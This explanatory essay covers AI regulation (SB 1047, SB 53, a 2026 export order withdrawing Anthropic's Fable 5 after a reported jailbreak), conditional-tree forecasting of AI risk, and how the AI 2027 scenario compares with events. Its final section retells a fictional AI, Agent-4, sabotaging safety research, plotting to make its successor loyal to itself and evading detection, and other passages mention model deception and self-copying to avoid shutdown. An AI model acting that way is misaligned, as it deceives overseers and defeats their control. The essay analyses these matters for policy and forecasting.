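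People following SB 1047 knew that Newsom had to decide by 30 September and that he could only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The withdrawal order had no public date, and hardly anyone expected the government to use export law for this purpose. Enough time has passed to judge the veto, which seems to have delayed and weakened California's rules. How much the withdrawal order matters depends on what officials, judges and Congress do next.

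### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million, a size that probably no model on the market had reached. It also covered versions of those models altered by a large amount of further training.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would not have been allowed to release a model if the risk was unreasonable. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

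### One governor, one month

The legislature passed the final version of the bill on 29 August 2024, and the governor had a month to sign or veto it. Lawmakers could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but they had not overridden any governor in more than forty years, so in practice the decision was the governor's alone.

A forecaster could have started with Newsom's record of vetoing about 15% of the bills that reached him in 2023. But SB 1047 had unusually powerful opponents, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker and a fellow California Democrat. If opposition this strong were five times as common among bills Newsom vetoed as among bills he signed, the chance of a veto would rise from 15% to about 47%.

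Some evidence suggested that the bill would become law. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The strongest late sign of a veto came on 17 September, when Newsom told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and worried about a chilling effect on the industry. After that, a veto was more likely than not, but still far from certain.

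### Delayed, and also weakened

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. DeepSeek's V3, released three months later, gives the first objection some support, because its final training run cost far less than the bill's threshold.

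Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on better rules. Their June 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
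| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but published risk assessments |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
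| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The veto delayed regulation by a year, since SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 is also weaker. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. SB 53 does add one useful duty, requiring large companies to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

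Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do little to explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 does, however, require less of companies. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed even that before the final vote.

SB 1047 might not have survived even if Newsom had signed it. Colorado's governor signed an ambitious AI law in May 2024, and the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to ban most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The White House had delayed and revised the order after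 a draft leaked and members of Congress from both parties objected, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

Trump's order does not cancel any state law. According to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), it directs the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds objectionable and a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. States that keep such laws could also lose broadband funding, from a pool of about $21 billion. The order names only Colorado's law, but SB 53 could end up on the list. By March 2026 the task force had not filed any lawsuits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) was certain that states would fight back.

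SB 1047 would have been a more tempting federal target than SB 53, so its audits and large penalties might have lasted only a year or two. The bill's supporters therefore lost a law that was stronger on paper, but they probably lost somewhat less protection in practice. The federal dispute started after the veto, so nobody weighing the decision in September 2024 could have considered its details.

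### Signs of federal control before June 2026

In December 2025, there was good evidence that the Trump administration would stay out of AI companies' way. By the following spring, there were signs of a change.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. At the end of that month, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed giving about 70 more organisations access (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves medicines (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security,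 Hassett Says* (2026)).

Trump was due to sign an order in late May. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the invited executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attribute this to a call from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. They thought the postponement was a mistake because, when a serious AI cyber threat arrived, the country would have only what the White House could improvise under political pressure.

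Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) would set a classified threshold for cyber abilities, and developers of models above it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The cancelled draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under Section 3(c) of the signed order, the framework cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

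Experts disagreed about how much that clause mattered. An article published on 8 June by Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that courts would immediately stop any permit system without plausible backing in a statute. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had argued at the signing that the order really created an involuntary licensing system. By 26 June, in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer could cite two events that fitted this prediction.

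### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The first event came on Friday 12 June, ten days after the signing, when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

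Officials and their allies gave two reasons. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a more specific reason from Sacks, who said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

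Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. The company later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do them too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government did not publish its evidence, and someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release.

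The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department has long had the power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has used it to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer never receives the model, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in certain countries. A small company sued on 23 June.

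The controls lasted 18 days. A lawsuit takes months, so no court could have ruled on them in time, and Just Security's warning about the courts mattered little in practice. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable came back on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases, and Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

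### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In the second event, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. The offices cited security and were still building their system for testing models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. It objected publicly, saying such a process should not become "the long-term default".

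The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer, which made OpenAI's agreement voluntary only in name. The action probably did affect OpenAI's thinking, since the company had just seen a rival lose its best product in an evening. But the White House had been working on reviews since at least early May. If Amazon's report had never reached the government, which is the smallest change that would have prevented the withdrawal order, the White House might still have made the same request. The order may therefore have only sped up something already under way.

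### What an observer could have prepared

In August 2024 a company could work out whether its next model would pass SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It could draft a safety plan to use if Newsom signed the bill. Supporters could prepare a narrower bill for the next session in case he vetoed it. Because his decision had a fixed deadline, nobody had to keep these preparations going for more than a month.

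A date that depends only on someone's schedule is less reliable, as executives learned when they flew to Washington in May. Outsiders may also learn little when a legal deadline passes. The framework required by the June order was reportedly finished in early August, roughly on time, but the White House kept it secret. Companies therefore cannot check their own models against a published number, as they could with SB 1047. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export rules on encryption had public thresholds for decades while the government's methods stayed classified, and proposes the same for AI.

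By early May, an observer could have expected officials to interfere with a release within the year, though nobody could have prepared for the withdrawal order on 12 June in particular. Anthropic was the most likely target, because the Pentagon had been in an open dispute with it since February and it had the model that worried officials most. The legal instrument was harder to guess. The Biden administration had briefly put the parameters of advanced models under export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which some lawyers would have taken as a sign that existing law did not cover such use.

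Organisations can prepare for such an event without knowing its date or legal form. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept their access. A hospital or software company that relied on Fable could have tested a second model and practised switching to it. Officials and developers could have agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone withdraws a product, a question Anthropic and Amazon started to discuss only afterwards. These precautions cost money every month and may never be needed.

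Forecasting became easier once the order was public, because talks were going on almost daily and both sides wanted a quick settlement. In the second half of June, *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026), an article on a small news site, reported prediction-market odds of 57% that Fable would return before 1 July. Fable returned on 1 July, so traders had the timing nearly right.

### Why the importance of June 2026 is still open

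The direct effects were modest. One company lost its best models for 18 days, and another released its own about two weeks late. The June events will prove important only if they began a lasting system of government approval. As Danto argued about 1618, a witness cannot know that something has begun until later events show it. Nobody can yet score the June events with Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, because the probability that such a system lasts is unknown.

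How the June order is remembered in the history of AI will depend on later events. If the government never uses the power again, the order will look like another episode in a quarrel between an administration and a company it disliked. If Congress passes one of the bills now before it, historians may credit the order with producing the law, much as people often credit a disaster with producing a safety rule. A court could decide that access to a model is not an export, which would take away the government's strongest threat. The next president could keep the system or drop it.

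Outsiders also have difficulty seeing how the system works. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. When a company releases a model later than expected, outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for the delay or the model wasn't ready.

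## Conditional trees: choosing indicators by how much they would change a forecast

Someone wondering whether the June 2026 order began a lasting system of government approval could follow court cases, bills in Congress, company announcements and the next election. Few people have time to follow all of these. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for choosing among them, called conditional trees. It ranks possible events by how much people expect to revise a longer-term forecast once they learn whether each event happened.

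In its first test, the method produced questions about AI risk that looked much more informative than popular questions on forecasting websites. But only eight people rated the questions for this comparison, and some of their ratings changed drastically within two months. In a related project, the institute found that even the best indicators due by 2030 would do little to settle disagreements about AI risk.

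### How to build a tree

In the test, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on the risks of AI, and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of forecasting events a few months or years ahead. The process had six steps:

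1. The interviewer asked for the person's probability of extinction by 2100.
2. The person listed events that could happen by a nearer date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot.
3. The person picked the best event, described it in more detail and gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that it happened.
4. They did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070.
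5. Afterwards, the institute's staff turned the events into questions with rules for deciding the answer.
6. Forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these figures to rank the questions.

The result is a tree because each event splits the future into two branches, and later events split those branches again. Interviewees learned the idea in about ten minutes, and several said it made them think in new ways.

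The 24 interviews led to 75 questions, and much of the work was in the fifth step. One interviewee imagined AI taking away many people's control over an important part of their lives, as a blacklist does, followed by an inadequate response. The staff wrote a question whose answer is yes if any of five things happens by 2030. For example, AI systems might stop 1% of a country's people from using their money for a year, or keep 5% of a democracy's adults from voting in a national election. This question is much easier to check, but it leaves out the inadequate response, which was half of the original idea.

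### The value of information

Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 2% chance of happening by 2100. An event that could happen by 2030 has a 10% chance, and if it happened she would raise her forecast to 8%. These figures also determine her forecast if the event does not happen, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 2%:

(2% − 0.1 × 8%) / 0.9 ≈ 1.3%

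Her forecast has a one in ten chance of rising by six points and a nine in ten chance of falling by two-thirds of a point. The expected rise and fall cancel out, but the average size of the change, in either direction, is 1.2 points.

McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If U is the disaster and c is the event, the value of information is

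VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U|not c), P(U)]

P(U) is the present forecast, and P(U|c) is the forecast if the event happens. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q,

KL[p, q] = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the example, the divergence is about 0.0528 if the event happens and 0.0013 if it does not, so the value of information is about 0.0064. This number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the highest value any event could have for that forecaster, which is the value of an event that reveals for certain whether the disaster will happen. For a forecast of 2%, the maximum is about 0.098, so the event would remove about 6.6% of her uncertainty.

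Two more invented events, for the same forecaster, show what the measure favours:

| Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not | Average size of change | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.3% | 1.2 points | 6.6% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 1 point | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 0.1 points | 1.3% |

The first two events move the forecast by about the same amount on average, but the first removes more than twice as much uncertainty. The third would be terrifying, but it is so unlikely that a forecaster would learn little by watching for it.

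Ranking events by the average change in the forecast would be simpler, but that change is not a valid measure of information by the standard in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019). Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid only if it matches what the information would be worth to someone facing some decision. They prove that the plain distance between the old and new forecasts fails this test whatever the decision, while the KL divergence passes it. Economists usually define the value of information as what a particular decision-maker would pay for it, but the institute's measure concerns only beliefs. A question can therefore rank highly even if its answer would come too late for anyone to act on it.

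### Eight raters and a ninefold advantage

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. On average, they thought AI had only a 0.25% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

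Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been chance (p = .10). These five questions scored highest:

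| Event | Due by | Average chance | Average rise in extinction risk if it happens | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the response barely lowers the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 23 times | 6.3% |
| AI locks many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 times | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 times | 1.7% |
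| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 times | 1.6% |
| Experts judge that small groups will be able to make a virus capable of extinction | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 times | 1.4% |

The highest score among the popular questions was only 0.28%, for the question of whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of controlling superintelligent AI.

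One rater accounted for most of the second question's score. This rater gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question removed 25% of the uncertainty for this rater, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Using the other seven's average instead of the published score would reduce the ninefold advantage to about sixfold.

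The ratings were also unstable. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person had rated the same question at 1.8% and the virus question at 43%. In the longer round the virus question got 1.2%, though the staff had changed its wording in between. Across all raters and questions due by 2030, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03. For later questions it was 0.99, although a few extreme ratings can produce a correlation that high.

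The comparison with popular questions was also somewhat uneven. The researchers chose most of the interview questions because they had done well in the first round, and adjusted their wording to make them informative. They chose the website questions by number of participants, and people use those sites to forecast things that interest them, such as whether AI will make a good film. It is therefore unsurprising that a deliberate search did better. The result is still useful to anyone who relies on popular questions for warnings, and McCaslin and colleagues present it only as initial evidence.

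Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each one. They put the chance of extinction at about 17% on average, and they found different questions informative than the superforecasters did. The most informative event for the experts was a world with no aligned AGI by 2070, meaning no highly capable AI that researchers trust to pursue the goals people intend. It removed 15% of their uncertainty, against 0.4% for the superforecasters. It raised the experts' forecasts by half on average but lowered the superforecasters', perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

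The experts also expected to learn far more from events due between 2040 and 2070 than from those due by 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63%. By their own judgment, then, they will learn little in the next few years about the outcome that worries them.

Scores for single questions cannot be added together, because a world with one of these disasters is more likely to have the others. Seven superforecasters therefore went through all 16 combinations of four high-scoring questions. If all four bad things happened, they would be 10.7 times as worried as now, and if none did, 0.3 times as worried. Some raters also changed their forecasts, because of either the exercise or events in the intervening months. One rater's forecast of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, which was enough to lift the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%.

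### Which questions already have answers

Most of the questions are due in 2030 or later, but a yes could come earlier. One asks whether a leading AI company will have a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030. The interviewee meant an AI system doing something harmful in real use, followed by an investigation that rules out a mistake. The final wording also accepts a public report from a leading company that its own model behaved deceptively. OpenAI published something like this in September 2024, a month after the study came out, reporting that o1-preview had knowingly made up answers in a small share of tests, often by inventing references.

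Read literally, the question therefore seems to have been answered with a yes within weeks. Yet the superforecasters had said that a yes would roughly triple their estimate of the chance of extinction, and it is hard to believe that they had invented references in mind. When a question accepts any of several events, a yes may mean only that the mildest one happened. The same problem affects a question about AI systems that buy things on their own, where a shopping product with a million users is enough for a yes. Companies already sell AI agents that can shop for people, so a yes well before 2030 is likely. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from this question, while the experts ranked it second among those due by 2030.

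None of the events in the five top questions has clearly happened. AI systems have not killed a million people or shut whole sections of a population out of their bank accounts. The revenue question requires revenue to keep doubling until 2030, so it could be answered no before then, but not yes. The virus question depends on a panel's verdict. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, officials were worried about what people might do with the model, not about the model seeking power, so the withdrawal is not a clear case of developers disabling an AI system for that reason.

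### Disagreements that short-term evidence would not settle

Indicators might be especially useful when two groups disagree, because the groups can agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

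The project's 22 participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, before 2100. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31.

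By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried expert's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments were not the reason for the change. The institute judged each crux by comparing the current gap between two people's forecasts with the gap they should expect after learning the answer. One of the best cruxes was expected to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5% of it.

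One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics did not trust theoretical arguments about such behaviour but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried experts would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. People often discuss near-term economic effects and progress on many ordinary abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes.

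Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor debate does not seem to explain the result. The sides also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming, with a median forecast on each side of about a 90% chance that AI would beat people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans around 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried experts from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents.

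The institute points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. This is partly true by definition, but it is also a reason not to expect the next few years to settle the argument. Governments will probably have to make decisions about AI in 2030 while informed people still disagree about the risk nearly as much as they do now.

### Warning signs and causes

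A conditional tree shows how much more likely one event is if another happens, but not why. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees whether an event would cause extinction or only warn of it. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting, but it does for policy, because preventing an event that is only a warning sign would not reduce the risk of extinction.

An event can be evidence of danger and also reduce that danger by prompting a response. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI locked many people out of services as if it did not. He pointed out that such an event suggests AI is dangerous but might also scare governments into action. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might have expected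 this kind of harm to prompt little response. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group did expect a series of increasingly deadly incidents to lower the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a method that deals with causes directly. Experts map the milestones that might lead to a major development in AI, with arrows from each milestone to those it would make possible. The best early warning signs, or "canaries", are milestones that many others depend on, because reaching one could open several routes forward at once. The paper sketches how this might work for harm from language models and for progress towards human-level AI.

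A causal map helps people decide what to do, since they can fund, delay or regulate a milestone on the path. Unlike the map, a conditional tree estimates how likely a milestone is and how much seeing it should change a forecast. The two methods would work well together, with experts drawing the map and forecasters then rating its most connected milestones by value of information. But the map's accuracy depends on how well the experts understand the way the technology develops, and AI milestones have not always arrived in the expected order.

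### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

A high value of information means that the raters expect to learn a lot from an event. Whether they are right depends on the accuracy of their conditional forecasts, and nobody can score the forecast of extinction before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts. Their raters often began with impossible combinations, such as a 50% chance of an event, an 8% chance of extinction if it happens, and an overall chance of extinction of only 2%. The event alone would contribute 4% (50% of 8%). Raters were asked to correct such answers, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

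An earlier tournament gives some idea of how well such forecasters do on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, in which neither side moved the other much. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to results on AI tests that companies then achieved.

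One burst of progress can make many such forecasts wrong together, so these errors are less damning than a long list of independent mistakes would be. They are also little evidence about the forecasts for 2100, since someone can be too cautious about test scores and right about extinction. But they do matter for the rankings, because raters who give an advance in AI a 5% chance when it really has a 50% chance will also misjudge how much they would learn from it.

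The institute has since tried to get more forecasts that it can check soon. In 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks several hundred specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, about the future of AI. A larger panel reduces the effect of any single extreme answer, and repeated surveys show whether opinions change when an indicator occurs. The institute also put its most informative questions on public websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten of them, including pairs that ask for the chance of extinction with and without a given event. Only one forecast in each pair will be scored, and not until 2100.

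A deeper objection to using exact probabilities here is that a single figure can't show both the lowest and the highest chance the evidence allows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that AI risk is more like this die than an ordinary one, because ignorance matters more than randomness. One interviewee in the trees study seems to have felt the same, and put the chance of extinction at more than 0.1% and less than 50%.

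Such ranges can make a ranking meaningless. In the earlier example, an event with a 10% chance removed 6.6% of the uncertainty. If the forecaster knows only that the chance lies between 2% and 20%, the figure could be from about 1% to 17%. That range is wider than the range of the superforecasters' average scores.

The method also misses events that no interviewee mentions. The interviews had finished by about May 2023, and none of the 75 questions concerns the dismissal of a leading company's chief executive, a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download, or an export order against an American model, all of which came later. This is partly because the forecast question was a distant one. The interviewees were looking for signs of extinction, and Altman's dismissal might have been weak evidence of that. The rule that events should be at least 10% likely would have excluded the dismissal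 anyway. That rule makes sense for choosing what to monitor, but it means a tree cannot serve as a list of possible surprises.

Choosing a nearer question avoids some of these problems. One example is whether American companies will need the government's permission to release advanced models in 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 30%. If Congress has a 15% chance of passing one of its bills by the end of 2027, and passage would raise the forecast to 80%, learning whether the bill passed would remove about 16% of the uncertainty on average. If a court has a 20% chance of ruling that access to a model is not an export, and that ruling would lower the forecast to 20%, learning the court's decision would remove only about 1%. On these figures, Congress would be much more useful to follow than the lawsuit. In 2029 anyone could check the forecast and whether the bill had mattered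 as much as expected.

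## AI 2027 and the UK's AI 2030 scenarios: comparing written futures with events

A conditional tree ranks possible events one at a time and leaves out how one event might lead to another. A scenario includes those connections by describing a whole future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does this month by month, with dates and figures. The British government's five scenarios, from June 2026, sketch the world in 2030 without giving probabilities.

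*AI 2027* is specific enough to check against events. By mid-2026 its authors judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed they had described. Their predictions of trends, such as revenue, had been more accurate than their predictions of decisions, such as what China's leaders would do. Nobody can check the UK's AI 2030 scenarios in this way, but officials can use them to test policies. The ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee vote, and readers cannot use either kind of scenario to predict such votes.

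### A story that splits at a vote

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay anticipated the American chip controls, wrote *AI 2027* with four others, including the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March, a new OpenBrain model outperforms the best human programmers. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and OpenBrain's staff can barely follow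 the work.

In AI 2027, training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, but leaves it with aims that differ from the company's. It plans to make the next model loyal to itself. Then an older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the research. Worried researchers write a memo, and someone leaks it to the New York Times. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

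*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 builds its successor, and the story ends in human extinction. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies about the same work. After the copies contradict one another, the company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

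Only two people would have to change their minds to reverse the vote, so the change satisfies the rule of minimal rewrite. AI 2027 therefore presents the future as highly contingent, much as Turner did with January 1933. But Turner had documents showing what a dozen real men were free to do, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues invented their committee. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way people could have stayed in control from the same starting point. They give no probability for either vote.

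The vote also does not settle the outcome on its own. In the slowdown ending, the president still has to persuade rival companies to hand over most of their computing power. Some of the people in charge fantasise about using AI to take over the world, but nobody tries, partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. With slightly different people in charge, the same vote could have led to a dictatorship.

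An earlier moment may matter more. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4. There would then be no memo, leak, committee or vote, and the turning point would be a safety test that found nothing wrong. That test would look as routine at the time as the hiring review did among the State Department's cables.

The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a different decisive choice. According to the podcasters Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss similar deals in December 2027 but do nothing because neither side wants to appear to give in. *Plan A* describes what the team thinks should happen, so it is not evidence that such a deal has become more likely.

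### Grading the story

The AI Futures Project's first assessment of its forecasts, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, expresses each result as a multiple of the story's pace. A multiple of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

Company valuations allow a rough comparison of *AI 2027* with events. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

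| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company, at a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Computing power | Fast growth, including a much larger training run | Mostly on pace, but probably no run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
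| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about what the authors had originally assumed for the start of the story |

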